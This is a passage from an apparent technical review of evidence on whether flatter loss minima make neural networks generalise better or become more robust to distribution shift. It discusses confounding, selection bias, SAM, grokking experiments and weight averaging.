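| VGG13 | Size of the weights | 61.0% | 3.0% |
| VGG13 | Size of the outputs | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| WideResNet | Size of the weights | 51.0% | 40.0% |
| WideResNet | Size of the outputs | 27.7% | 31.3% |

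For the ResNet-18, larger perturbations also raised R² from 0.21 to 0.68 when complexity was measured by the size of the weights. For the VGG13, they raised R² from 0.42 to 0.72, but β₂ became negative, meaning that larger weights were associated with smaller gaps at equal sharpness. No combination worked well for the WideResNet. When Cheng and colleagues pooled eight groups of networks with different architectures and optimisers, the rate at large perturbations was 27.0% with the size of the weights and 6.6% with the size of the outputs.

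These results do not show that flatness improves robustness. The gap is test loss minus training loss on data from the training distribution, so the study measures neither accuracy nor performance under distribution shift. The networks in a comparison can also differ in their training settings. If higher learning rates give smaller gaps, any two quantities that both fall as the learning rate rises can therefore have a low contradiction rate.

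The third reason is that the size of the outputs largely reflects confidence, which affects test loss directly. Cheng and colleagues compute this size from the logits after subtracting each example's mean. Suppose a network gets 5% of its test images wrong, each with the correct class's logit 5 below the predicted class's. Those errors add about 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 to the test loss. Doubling all the logits raises this to about 0.5 without changing any predictions. The measure may therefore predict the loss gap well but be of little use for predicting accuracy.

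### Claims of strong correlation for new measures

New sharpness measures continue to appear, usually with the claim that they correlate better than older ones. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025), for example, proposes a measure of how unevenly curvature is spread among the directions of weight space and reports a strong rank correlation with ordinary generalisation. To interpret such a result, readers need to know which training settings varied and whether the correlation holds when the learning rate is fixed.

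The results for adaptive sharpness show why the list of settings matters. In experiments by Kwon and colleagues, its advantage over plain sharpness came almost entirely from networks that differed in weight decay. If weight decay had been fixed, adaptive sharpness would have looked little better than plain sharpness.

The learning rate is a good baseline and requires no measurement of the network. In the six-network grid, 2/η ranks 12 of the 15 pairs correctly and ties on the other three, which gives a τ of 12/15 = 0.8. Sharpness has a τ of only 0.6, which is no evidence that the loss surface adds predictive information. A new measure should at least predict better than the training settings alone.

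A correlation may also fail to carry over to another set of experiments. *Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures are fragile: minor changes to training can alter them a lot while barely affecting the network's performance. It scores fragility for three architectures on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. The number of parameters scores 0, since training does not change it. A PAC-Bayes measure based on flatness scores about 0.5, and a version that scales the perturbations to the size of the weights scores about 0.25, so scaling reduces the fragility but does not remove it.

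### Too little overlap

To separate the effect of sharpness from that of the learning rate, a study needs networks with the same learning rate and clearly different sharpness, or with the same sharpness and clearly different learning rates. Statisticians call this overlap. Full-batch gradient descent at the edge of stability provides almost no overlap, because the sharpness λmax stays near 2/η, where η is the learning rate.

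The twelve networks in the earlier worked example had sharpness values near 200, 100 and 50 at learning rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. Differences between learning rates account for 99.5% of the variation in sharpness, leaving 0.5% among networks trained at the same rate. A regression that compares only networks with the same learning rate therefore has about 14 times the uncertainty it would have if it could use all the variation, and offsetting that would take nearly 200 times as many networks.

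Researchers can avoid this loss of precision by assuming that the learning rate has a simple effect, such as a straight line, but then the assumption determines the answer. In the same example, average errors were 30%, 27% and 24%, and sharpness had no effect at all. A regression on learning rate and sharpness nevertheless fits the three averages exactly:

error = 27 − 100 × learning rate + 0.02 × sharpness

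The regression attributes half of the improvement from 30% to 24% to flatness because it models the effect of the learning rate, η, as linear when the true effect is curved. Sharpness is close to 2/η, so it accounts for the nonlinear part of the effect that the linear term misses.

Small batches and momentum can change λmax at a fixed learning rate, which creates some overlap in λmax between runs with different learning rates. But they may also affect accuracy in other ways, in which case they replace one confounder with another.

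### Selecting networks by their training loss

Keeping only networks with a low training loss makes their sharpness easier to compare, but it can also create a correlation. Suppose that the learning rate affects only sharpness and that augmentation affects only shifted error. An experimenter trains equal numbers of networks in each cell:

| | Weak augmentation | Strong augmentation |
|---|---|---|
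| Low learning rate (sharp) | 30% error | 20% error |
| High learning rate (flat) | 30% error | 20% error |

Suppose sharp and flat networks both average 25% error, but the experimenter discards networks with a low learning rate and strong augmentation because they train too slowly to reach the required loss. The remaining sharp networks average 30%, while the flat ones still average 25%, so flatness appears to help. If networks with a high learning rate and strong augmentation fail instead, because their steps are too noisy, the sharp networks average 25% and the remaining flat ones 30%, so flatness appears to hurt.

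If two training settings both affect the training loss, keeping only the networks that reach a required loss introduces selection bias, because the settings become statistically related among the networks that remain. Training every network long enough to reach the required loss avoids this problem, but training time then varies with the settings and becomes another possible confounder.

The cutoff made a large difference to some of Nakai and colleagues' results. Basic sharpness had the third-lowest regret of the 40 measures with the cutoff and the fourteenth-lowest without it. The ranking of measures therefore depends on a choice that the researchers did not make in advance. This does not prove that the cutoff introduced bias, because the discarded runs may have included many that underfit.

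### Adjusting for a consequence of sharpness

Controlling for more variables is not always better. Suppose that a certain reduction in sharpness raises in-distribution accuracy by 2 points, and that each of those points brings 0.8 points of shifted accuracy. Suppose that it also improves shifted accuracy by 0.4 points in some other way. The total effect is

2 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 2 points

Comparing only networks with equal in-distribution accuracy leaves a 0.4-point effect of flatness on robustness. This correctly measures the benefit of flatness beyond its effect on in-distribution accuracy, but it understates the total effect by 80%.

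Leaving in-distribution accuracy out of the analysis can cause the opposite error. If the learning rate affects accuracy directly, the analysis attributes some of the learning rate's effect to sharpness. Whether to adjust for accuracy depends on which quantity influences the other, which cannot be determined from the correlations alone.

Nakai and colleagues encountered this difficulty with calibration error, the mismatch between a network's confidence and its accuracy. They used regression to remove the part of calibration error that training loss and training error could predict. With the cutoff on training loss, selecting networks by the adjusted measure gave worse results than selecting by the original, with a regret of 0.307 instead of 0.206. Without the cutoff, the adjusted measure gave better results. They note that such an adjustment can remove useful information along with the confounding.

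A low training loss makes a network look flat because its predictions are confident, which is a reason to adjust for loss. But sharpness may also affect how far the loss can fall, since gradient descent cannot settle in regions that are too sharp for its learning rate. If so, adjusting for loss would remove part of the effect of sharpness on robustness. Learning rate, batch size and weight decay do not have this problem when the experimenter fixes them before training, because the final sharpness cannot have influenced them.

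## Experiments that change sharpness on purpose

Researchers have tried to make networks flatter or sharper to see whether accuracy changes. They changed the learning rate, trained with SAM, added regularisation or penalised flatness directly. Lower sharpness often did not improve accuracy, and some sharper networks were more accurate. But each of these methods also changes other things about training, and only one of the five main studies tested its networks on shifted data.

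### What an intervention has to do

An intervention isolates the effect of flatness only if it changes sharpness and affects accuracy only through that change. The experimenter also needs to measure whether sharpness changed, because a method designed to find flat minima may not find them.

Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network comes closest to a clean test, because it changes λmax without changing any predictions. Supporters of flatness can reasonably object that this doesn't test whether training should aim for flatter solutions, which compute different functions. Adaptive sharpness also doesn't change under such rescalings.

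Experimenters usually change sharpness by changing a training setting, which can also affect accuracy in other ways. If a new setting lowers sharpness and raises accuracy by 3 points, flatness may have contributed all 3 points or none of them. If accuracy stays the same, flatness may have added 2 points while another effect of the setting removed 2.

Experiments can test whether sharpness alone determines accuracy by producing the same change in sharpness under different conditions. If it did, equal changes in sharpness would bring equal changes in accuracy, whatever produced them.

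### The same change in λmax at two batch sizes

For one such test, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, trained a VGG-11 without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, with batch sizes of 100 or 5,000. Each run used a constant learning rate and stopped at 99% training accuracy, and every setting started from the same initial weights. They used in-distribution accuracy as the outcome measure.

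| Change | Batch size | λmax | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate | 100 | Falls | Rises |
| Higher learning rate | 5,000 | Falls | Levels off |
| Stronger SAM | 100 | Falls | Rises |
| Stronger SAM | 5,000 | Falls | Stays level or drops slightly |

With batches of 5,000, λmax stayed close to 2/η, so a tenfold increase in the learning rate η made the network about ten times flatter by this measure. Beyond a certain learning rate, the extra flatness did not improve accuracy. Across runs with batches of 200, 500 and 50,000, a high learning rate gradually helped less as batch size increased, and sometimes it reduced accuracy.

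Kaur and colleagues found that small-batch networks were much more accurate than large-batch networks with similar λmax. They made this comparison because the small-batch networks were flatter at any given learning rate, so flatness might have helped only once λmax was low enough. Batch sharpness probably can't explain the difference in accuracy either. In Andreyev and Beneventano's experiments, it settled near 2/η at every batch size. If it did so here, networks with the same learning rate had about the same batch sharpness but different accuracy.

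The SAM result needs more care, because SAM does something different at each batch size. It first moves the weights uphill and then uses the gradient it finds there:

perturbed weights = old weights + ρ × gradient ÷ length of gradient

new weights = old weights − η × gradient at the perturbed weights

SAM normally computes both gradients from the current mini-batch. With batches of 100, it therefore protects against a perturbation chosen for those 100 examples, whereas with batches of 5,000 the perturbation is close to the worst one for the whole training set. This may partly explain why SAM helped only with small batches.

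Kaur and colleagues found the same pattern for SAM in a residual network without batch normalisation. But in a VGG-11 with batch normalisation, SAM improved accuracy at both batch sizes, although they ran only one seed per setting. Higher learning rates also helped normalised networks with large batches.

#### Scaling, dropout and batch normalisation

In three further tests, λmax and accuracy did not change together. In one, the learning rate rose in proportion to the batch size, from 0.005 with batches of 100 to 0.025 with batches of 500. Test accuracy hardly changed, but λmax was lower at the higher learning rates. Accuracy seemed to depend on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, whereas λmax also depended on the learning rate itself.

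The dropout experiment used a small fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. As the dropout rate increased, sharpness (λmax) kept falling, but accuracy improved slightly only up to a rate of 0.2 and fell at very high rates. With batches of 100 and a learning rate of 0.1, a network with a dropout rate of 0.7 was flatter but less accurate than one with a rate of 0.1.

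Batch normalisation lowered accuracy at low learning rates and raised it at high ones, but it barely changed λmax at most learning rates.

These results make it very unlikely that the learning rate and SAM improve ordinary accuracy only by lowering λmax. Flatness could still make some contribution that another effect cancels in large-batch training. Kaur and colleagues limit their conclusion to λmax and note that other measures, such as the Hessian trace, might behave differently. They matched the networks' training accuracy but not their training loss, which also affects λmax.

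### Ten matched seeds

Mason-Williams and colleagues tested robustness more directly, by evaluating networks on corrupted images. They compared an unregularised baseline to networks trained with weight decay, augmentation (random crops and flips), SAM, or SAM combined with one of the other two.

For each of ten seeds, they trained one network per condition. Networks with the same seed started from the same weights and saw the training examples in the same order, so a lucky starting point could not favour one condition. If a regulariser had no effect, the chance of all ten pairs favouring it would be 1 in 1,024. In the main experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, all ten pairs differed in the same direction on every measure for both SAM and augmentation.

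The table shows the averages. Training accuracy is the sum of the test accuracy and generalisation gap that Mason-Williams and colleagues report. Corruption accuracy is the average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. A higher relative flatness means a sharper minimum.

| Condition | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 58.6% | 35 |
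| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 58.6% | 60 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 66.3% | 75 |
| Weight decay + SAM | 100% | 80.2% | 67.1% | 89 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 68.8% | 2,903 |
| Augmentation + SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 71.4% | 4,971 |

Augmentation with SAM raised corruption accuracy by 12.8 points and made the network about 140 times sharper. Weight decay also made the network sharper but left corruption accuracy unchanged. The Fisher–Rao norm and the average loss change under random perturbations also rose in every regularised condition.

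Accuracy rose by 18.8 points on clean test images but by less on corrupted ones, so the drop from clean to corrupted images grew from 13.4 to 19.4 points. Augmentation with SAM made the network better at the task in general, which may account for the whole gain in corruption accuracy.

Matching seeds prevents differences in starting point from affecting both sharpness and accuracy, but the intervention can still change accuracy through something other than sharpness. Random crops and flips, for example, give the network more varied training examples, which can improve accuracy regardless of how the loss surface changes.

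Some other experiments were exceptions. A VGG-19 trained with SAM on CIFAR-100 was sharper than its baseline but less accurate on both ordinary and corrupted images. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, SAM improved a pretrained VGG-19's corruption accuracy from 39.1% to 41.8% without a statistically significant increase in sharpness.

#### The sign depends on which setting changes

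Mason-Williams and colleagues repeated the ResNet-18 experiment with other learning rates and batch sizes. Relative flatness is in brackets:

| Learning rate | Batch size | Corruption accuracy, baseline | Corruption accuracy, augmentation + SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 256 | 58.6% (35) | 71.4% (4,971) |
| 0.001 | 128 | 63.0% (28) | 72.9% (7,533) |
| 0.01 | 256 | 70.8% (17) | 73.5% (1,173) |
| 0.01 | 128 | 72.0% (8.8) | 73.6% (2,354) |

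The sharper network is more robust in each row, but the flatter network is more robust in every comparison down the baseline column. Regularisation and changing the learning rate both improved corruption accuracy but moved sharpness in opposite directions.

The benefit of regularisation also depended heavily on the baseline. A higher learning rate and a smaller batch raised the baseline's corruption accuracy by 13.4 points, slightly more than augmentation and SAM had added at the original settings. At the new settings, augmentation and SAM added only 1.6 points.

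### Could training loss explain the sharper minima?

The augmented networks fit their training data less closely than the baseline did, and a higher training loss can make a network look sharper. With augmentation and SAM, the networks got about 2.3% of the training examples wrong, so their average training loss was at least 0.016. In separate runs with the baseline settings, the training loss was about 0.0001.

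A difference of this size could account for the whole increase in relative flatness. For the output layer under cross-entropy, the definition reduces to

relative flatness = average over examples of (length of the features)² × (spread of the class weights)

The spread is the variance of the classes' weight vectors, with each class counted according to its predicted probability. If the network gives one class a probability of 1 − ε and another ε, then

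spread = ε(1 − ε) × (distance between the two weight vectors)²

A baseline loss of 0.0001 corresponds to a typical confidence of 99.99%, or ε = 0.0001. If confidence falls to 98.5%, ε(1 − ε) grows almost 150-fold, provided the features and weights stay the same size. The measured increase, from 35 to 4,971, is about 140-fold.

An experiment that varied the SAM radius ρ fits this explanation well. The networks had no augmentation, and their training accuracy is again the sum of test accuracy and gap:

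| SAM radius ρ | Training accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 58.6% | 35 |
| 0.0025 | 100% | 60.1% | 22 |
| 0.005 | 100% | 61.0% | 58 |
| 0.025 | 100% | 64.2% | 70 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 66.3% | 75 |
| 0.25 | 93% | 68.5% | 4,876 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 52.8% | 4,156 |

Relative flatness stayed below 100 while the network fitted every training example, and it jumped 65-fold once the network made training errors. At the smallest radius, SAM made the network flatter and slightly more robust than the baseline.

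The pattern was similar in a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. With augmentation, it classified only about 74% of its training images correctly, and its relative flatness was 38,466, compared with 347 for the baseline.

Mason-Williams and colleagues do not rule out this explanation. They trained every network for 100 epochs to keep the comparison fair, and they note that the augmented networks only approximately converged. They showed that the sharpness does not come from measuring on altered images, since relative flatness was 5,105 on the plain training images. But they matched training loss only in small regression problems, where networks learning different mathematical functions had different sharpness at the same loss. They did not compare regularised and unregularised classifiers in that experiment.

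In another experiment, they trained on random labels, and the loss stayed nearly fixed. All the networks reached 100% training accuracy, with losses between 0.00010 and 0.00011. The Fisher–Rao norm rose from 0.03 with correct labels to 283 with completely random ones. But they measured sharpness against the original labels rather than the random ones used in training, so the loss used in the measurement was high. Relative flatness at the output layer depends on the predicted probabilities, not the labels. With training loss almost equal, switching to random labels raised it by only about 40%, from 34 to 47.

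If training loss explains the large sharpness values, the augmented networks are not good evidence that sharp minima help. They are not evidence that flat minima help either, because accuracy on corrupted inputs improved even though none of the three sharpness measures fell. Mason-Williams and colleagues describe the causal relationship between training method, learned function and sharpness as unresolved.

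### Why SAM is an impure intervention

SAM lowered λmax in the VGG-11 experiments, but in the matched-seed experiments it usually raised relative flatness, a measure whose higher values indicate a sharper network. Researchers therefore cannot assume that SAM makes a network flatter by every measure. Even when it does, flatness may not be the reason for a gain in accuracy. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) shows this with a task small enough to analyse mathematically.

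Wen and colleagues trained networks with two layers and a ReLU between them on 100 examples, then tested them on inputs from the same distribution. Each input is a list of 30 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. Wen and colleagues measured sharpness by the Hessian trace and ran SAM on one example at a time, a version that in theory favours a low trace.

| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does SAM find a solution that generalises? |
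|---|---|---|
| Without biases | Yes | Yes |
| With biases | No | No |
| With biases and simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted input, and it allows the neuron to respond to a single training example. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026) gives a construction in which the neuron's weights are the 30 entries of a training example x and its bias is −29. For x, the weighted sum is 30, so the neuron receives 30 − 29 = 1 and fires. Any other input differs in at least one entry, so its weighted sum is at most 28 and the neuron does not fire.

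With one such neuron for each training example, the network can memorise the data, giving the correct output on all 100 examples and zero on every other input. A network with only four neurons can solve the task properly, with each neuron firing for one of the four possible combinations of the first two entries.

The Hessian trace is the same in both networks. Under the loss ½(output − target)², it equals the average squared length of the output's gradient, because both networks fit the data exactly. Each example activates one neuron, and the gradient involves only that neuron:

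trace = 1 (output weight) + 30 (input weights) + 1 (bias) = 32

Rescaling the layers lowers both traces to 2√31 ≈ 11.1. Wen and colleagues proved that no network of this kind can fit the data with a lower trace. The memorising network and the correct one are therefore both as flat as possible.

The two networks differ greatly in the size of their weights. Before rescaling, the squared weights add up to 100 × (30 + 29² + 1) = 87,200 in the memorising network and 4 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 16 in the correct one. Weight decay would favour the correct network, while a method that only minimised the trace would favour neither.

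In the experiments with biases, SAM found flatter solutions than gradient descent with weight decay did, but SAM's solutions generalised much worse. Without biases, both methods generalised perfectly. With layer normalisation, which here divides the hidden layer's outputs by their combined length, equally flat memorising and correct solutions exist again. This time SAM found one that generalised almost perfectly. Something other than a low trace must have led it there, but Wen and colleagues do not know what.

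A gain in accuracy from SAM is therefore weak evidence that flatness helps. The failure with biases is stronger evidence against a general rule, because it shows that a flatter solution can be much less accurate. However, the task is artificial, and the proofs use the plain trace rather than adaptive sharpness.

### Penalising flatness

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, took the opposite approach and pushed networks away from flat solutions. They trained on

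loss = cross-entropy − strength × relative flatness

The second term rewards sharpness. A ResNet-10 trained on CIFAR-10 with this term for 200 epochs had low validation accuracy at first, but accuracy rose sharply after the term was removed. Relative flatness fell from 2,210 just before the removal to 1.91 at the end of training. With the term in place throughout, validation accuracy reached about 60%, compared with about 78% at best. A vision transformer trained on 100 ImageNet classes reached about 38% with the term and 43% without it.

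The delay resembles grokking, in which a network fits its training data, does badly on new data for a long time and then suddenly learns to generalise. Han and colleagues also studied ordinary grokking in a small transformer that learned modular arithmetic. Relative flatness stayed high while the network memorised its training data, then dropped near the point where the network began to generalise.

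In a second experiment, for comparison, Han and colleagues added a loss term that discouraged neural collapse, the tendency of a classifier's features to gather around one point per class. The features became less clustered, but accuracy and relative flatness hardly changed, so an extra term that competes with cross-entropy does not always reduce accuracy.

The sharpness term is still far from isolating the effect of sharpness. Because of the factor ε(1 − ε), a network can raise its relative flatness by making less confident predictions, while cross-entropy rewards more confident ones. Han and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and note that the term works well only while predictions are uncertain. The term may therefore have lowered accuracy by interfering with learning. They also applied standard regularisation after removing the term, which may partly explain the recovery.

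The results also don't show that flatness is strictly necessary. The network whose training rewarded sharpness throughout still reached 60% on ten classes, where guessing would give 10%. The ResNet-18 with augmentation and SAM had a relative flatness of 4,971 and a test accuracy of 90.8%. The two networks' flatness values are not directly comparable, because Han and colleagues used a faster formula that gives an upper bound, but the ResNet-18 was clearly both accurate and sharp compared with its own baseline.

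### Flat networks that still memorised

Harwani tested whether making a network flatter is enough to trigger grokking. The experiments trained transformers with one or two layers to add two numbers modulo 97 or 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. A run counted as generalising once both training and validation accuracy exceeded 99%.

With SAM alone, none of 180 runs generalised. With weight decay, with or without SAM, 198 of 200 did. These are the averages for one-layer networks and addition modulo 113:

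| Training method | Runs that generalised | Final validation accuracy | λmax | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0 of 5 | 31% | 0.0021 | 48 |
| SAM (ρ = 0.5) | 0 of 5 | 42% | 0.00003 | 0.28 |
| Weight decay | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.055 | 9.2 |
| SAM (ρ = 0.5) + weight decay | 5 of 5 | 100% | 1.3 | 1,562 |

Training with SAM alone produced by far the flattest networks, but they did not generalise fully. They had done more than memorise the training data, since their validation accuracy was above the less than 1% that guessing would give. The sharpest networks in the table generalised perfectly.

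Han and colleagues' best reply is that they claim flatness is necessary for generalisation, not that it is sufficient. They had already written that a flat network fails if its features on the training data do not represent new data well, which is consistent with the 180 failures with SAM alone. They also reported that encouraging flatness does not substantially improve accuracy.

The sharp networks that generalised are a more serious problem for their claim. By their own measure, networks trained with both SAM and weight decay were more than thirty times sharper than the unregularised networks that failed to generalise. Networks trained with weight decay alone were flatter than unregularised ones (9.2 against 48), which supports their claim, although the values varied widely between seeds. They could also argue that flatness matters when generalisation begins, whereas Harwani measured it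 at the end of training.

Harwani's strongest reply is that relative flatness can change with a network's confidence or the scale of its output weights even if all its classifications stay the same. The sharpness term may therefore have delayed generalisation by making networks less confident, and flatness may have played no role.

But the same objection applies to Harwani's own λmax values. Without weight decay, the predictions can keep becoming more confident, which drives λmax towards zero. The contrast between flat networks that fail and sharp ones that generalise may therefore partly reflect training loss. Harwani also reports λmax divided by the squared length of the weights, but this does not remove the effect of confidence. Correcting for weight size would require multiplying by the squared length instead, as adaptive sharpness in effect does. A rough version of this correction, using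 the published averages, leaves the four methods in the same order.

### Faster generalisation with SAM

SAM could not trigger grokking by itself, but it often sped up grokking when combined with weight decay. One-layer networks trained on addition modulo 97 took about 11,200 epochs on average to grok with weight decay alone, and about 2,800 when SAM with a radius of 1 was added. The reduction in computation is smaller because each SAM step needs two gradients.

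Harwani attributes the speed-up to a stricter stability limit. Under a quadratic approximation, SAM behaves as if the curvature were λ(1 + γλ) instead of λ, where γ grows with the radius. With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent is stable up to λ = 200. If γ = 0.005, SAM is stable only up to about λ = 124. Gradient descent would therefore stay at a memorising solution with a curvature of 150, while SAM would leave it. Weight decay could then steer training towards a solution with smaller weights.

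In the one-layer networks, adding SAM to weight decay raised the final λmax at 17 of the 18 combinations of radius and modulus, so the sharpness measurements do not confirm that the faster runs ended in flatter regions. SAM may have made the networks flatter earlier in training, but Harwani reports sharpness only for the final weights. Harwani also found speed-ups in image and text classifiers, but their cause was harder to isolate.

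## The evidence that flatter solutions are more robust

Some of the evidence that flatter solutions are more robust avoids the confounders described so far. A theorem about shifted data does not depend on how the network was trained. Averaging the weights from a single training run makes a network flatter without changing the learning rate or batch size. Research on adversarial attacks has produced a guarantee based on flatness, but the proof of that guarantee contains an error.

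### A bound on the loss under shift

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, derive an upper limit on a network's loss on shifted data and then express part of it in terms of sharpness. The first step divides the space of possible examples into K cells. Let ε be the largest difference in loss between a training example and any other example in the same cell. If a shift moves examples only within their cells, it raises the loss by about ε at most. An example that moves to another cell can cost more, up to the highest possible loss, M. With n training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

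shifted loss ≤ training loss + M × d + 2ε + 3M × √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/δ))/n)

Here d measures how differently the training examples and an equally large sample of shifted examples are spread over the cells. It is zero if every cell contains equal numbers of both. Small cells keep ε low, but they increase K and make it easier for a shift to move examples from one cell to another.

The second step replaces ε with a limit based on sharpness. In each cell, take the training example with the highest loss, and let r be its distance from the nearest point in the cell where the loss is lowest. The loss difference between them is roughly ½ × curvature × r², where the curvature describes how the loss changes with the example, not with the weights. Sharpness limits this curvature in the networks that Zou and colleagues study, which gives

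ε ≤ ½r² × (c × sharpness + (4/3) × q × r)

Sharpness here is the squared size of the weights times the Hessian trace. The constant q limits how fast the curvature varies within a cell, and c depends on the training examples and the size of the network.

The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons with random, fixed input weights, so training changes only the output weights. The inequality also holds only with a certain probability over those random weights. The formula for this probability gives about 20% in high dimensions if the squared length of each input equals the number of input dimensions, as one of the paper's corollaries assumes, and a higher value if the inputs are longer.

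The proof of the second step also has a gap. It treats ε as the highest training loss in a cell minus the lowest loss anywhere in that cell. Suppose these losses are 0.1 and 0.05, and a shifted example in the same cell has a loss of 2. The proof's version of ε is 0.05, but the true value is at least 1.9. As written, the proof leaves out the shifted examples that matter most for robustness, which are those with a higher loss than any training example.

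Even a correct upper bound does not determine which of two networks is more robust. If the bound is 0.9 for a sharp network and 0.5 for a flat one, their actual losses could still be 0.2 and 0.4. The bound can also be too loose to rule anything out. In one simulation, Zou and colleagues used 500 training examples and 1,000 cells, which makes the bound's last term about 5M at 95% confidence, although the loss can never exceed M. Bringing that term below M would take more than 12,500 examples.

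### The experiments behind the bound

The theorem applies regardless of the training settings, but the experiments that support it are again confounded. In the simplest one, Zou and colleagues fitted linear models to 50 data points with different penalties on the size of the coefficients. They then rotated the true coefficients away from those used in training. Models with stronger penalties were flatter, and their loss rose less.

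The penalty could produce this result even if flatness had no effect, because it shrinks the predictions towards zero. Suppose the true coefficients have length 1, the fitted coefficients are c times the true ones, and the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1. Rotating the true coefficients by 180° reverses their signs and raises the loss, measured as half the average squared error, from ½(1 − c)² to ½(1 + c)². This increase of 2c is smaller when c is closer to zero, and there is no increase when c = 0 and the model predicts zero for every input.

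The other experiments measured the accuracy of neural networks on shifted data:

- On handwritten digits at unfamiliar rotations, they compared four training methods with six random seeds each.
- On tumour images from an unfamiliar hospital, they compared 18 networks with different seeds and hyperparameters.
- On PACS, they trained 60 networks for each of the four artistic styles.

Flatter networks tended to be more accurate in all three. For PACS, Zou and colleagues removed the average difference between styles before pooling the results, which eliminates one shared cause of sharpness and accuracy. But training methods or hyperparameters still varied within each plot, and either could have affected both. Zou and colleagues also measured sharpness without normalising the logits, so differences in confidence could have contributed to the correlation.

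### Averaging weights along a training run

Weight averaging provides better evidence, because the averaged network comes from the same training run as the networks it combines. In *SWAD*, Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) applied it to domain generalisation, where a network trains on several kinds of data and is then tested on a new kind. Their method averages the weights from every training step, starting when the loss on held-out data stops falling and ending when that loss begins to rise.

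Cha and colleagues used five image datasets and started each network from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy on the unseen domain. It includes two baselines, the published one and their own rerun of it.

| Training method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, published | 85.5% | 77.5% | 66.5% | 46.1% | 40.9% | 63.3% |
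| Ordinary training, repeated | 84.2% | 77.3% | 67.6% | 47.8% | 44.0% | 64.2% |
| SAM | 85.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% | 43.3% | 44.3% | 64.5% |
| SWAD | 88.1% | 79.1% | 70.6% | 50.0% | 46.5% | 66.9% |
| SAM + SWAD | 87.1% | 78.5% | 69.9% | 45.3% | 46.5% | 65.5% |

The paper's headline gain is 3.6 points over the published baseline, but the gain over the repeated baseline is 2.7 points. Most of the difference comes from DomainNet, where Cha and colleagues trained for three times as many steps. The smaller gain is still substantial, and SWAD improved accuracy on all five collections.

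SWAD also made the networks flatter. On PACS, Cha and colleagues measured the average rise in loss at several distances from the final weights, and SWAD had the smallest rise in every comparison. They then plotted the loss on a plane through three sets of weights from late in training. Ordinary training ended near the edge of a flat region, while the average of the three lay near its centre and near the centre of the low-loss region on the unseen domain. This supports the picture of a loss surface that keeps its shape but moves slightly between domains, at least on a two-dimensional slice and for changes of artistic style.

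In-distribution accuracy cannot explain the whole gain. A separate experiment on PACS measured both kinds of accuracy. CutMix augments data by pasting part of one image into another, and SWA is an older averaging method that samples the weights less often.

| Training method | In-distribution accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.6% | 85.3% |
| CutMix | 97.6% | 83.8% |
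| SAM | 97.4% | 85.5% |
| SWA | 97.1% | 85.9% |
| SWAD | 97.7% | 87.1% |

CutMix and SWAD were almost equally accurate on familiar styles, but SWAD was 3.3 points better on unfamiliar ones. Similarly, on ImageNet, SWAD raised ordinary accuracy only from 76.5% to 77.0%, but it raised accuracy on the renditions in ImageNet-R from 36.7% to 38.8%.

Part of SWAD's advantage comes from choosing when to average. On PACS and VLCS, averaging after every step over a fixed interval gave 81.7% accuracy on shifted data, about the same as averaging every 100 steps (81.6%). Using the held-out loss to choose the interval raised accuracy to 83.0%. This choice excludes weights from after the network begins to overfit, which could help whether or not the result is flatter.

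### SAM on unfamiliar domains

If flatness were the main reason for SWAD's success, SAM should help too, since it searches for flat regions directly. Cha and colleagues tuned SAM and ordinary training with the same kind of hyperparameter search. SAM's average accuracy was 1.2 points above the published baseline but only 0.3 above the repeated baseline. Compared with the repeated baseline, SAM was 2.0 points better on OfficeHome and 4.5 points worse on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different camera locations.

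In the separate PACS experiment, SAM raised in-distribution accuracy by a statistically significant 0.8 points, but its 0.2-point gain on unfamiliar styles was not significant. SAM's networks were flatter on average than the ordinary ones, so greater flatness did not reliably bring greater robustness. Supporters of the flatness explanation can answer that SWAD's networks were flatter still. SAM also changes every step of training, so its results, good or bad, do not isolate the effect of flatness.

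### Averaging as a cheap ensemble

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, explain the gains from weight averaging without flatness. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, which reduces the errors they do not share. Averaging the weights does nearly the same thing if the networks are close together. Let w̄ be the average of M sets of weights, and let dₘ be the displacement of network m from it. For small displacements,

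prediction of network m ≈ prediction at w̄ + gradient · dₘ

The displacements add up to zero, so the average of the M predictions is approximately the prediction at w̄. The error in this approximation grows with the square of the distances. For a squared loss, the expected error on shifted data is then

error ≈ bias² + variance/M + (1 − 1/M) × covariance

The bias is the error that remains after averaging over all possible training runs. The variance measures how much the predictions differ from run to run, and the covariance measures how much two networks tend to err in the same direction. If the variance is 0.04 and the covariance is 0.01, averaging ten networks reduces the error these two terms contribute from 0.04 to 0.013. If the covariance is also 0.04, all the networks make the same errors and averaging doesn't reduce the error.

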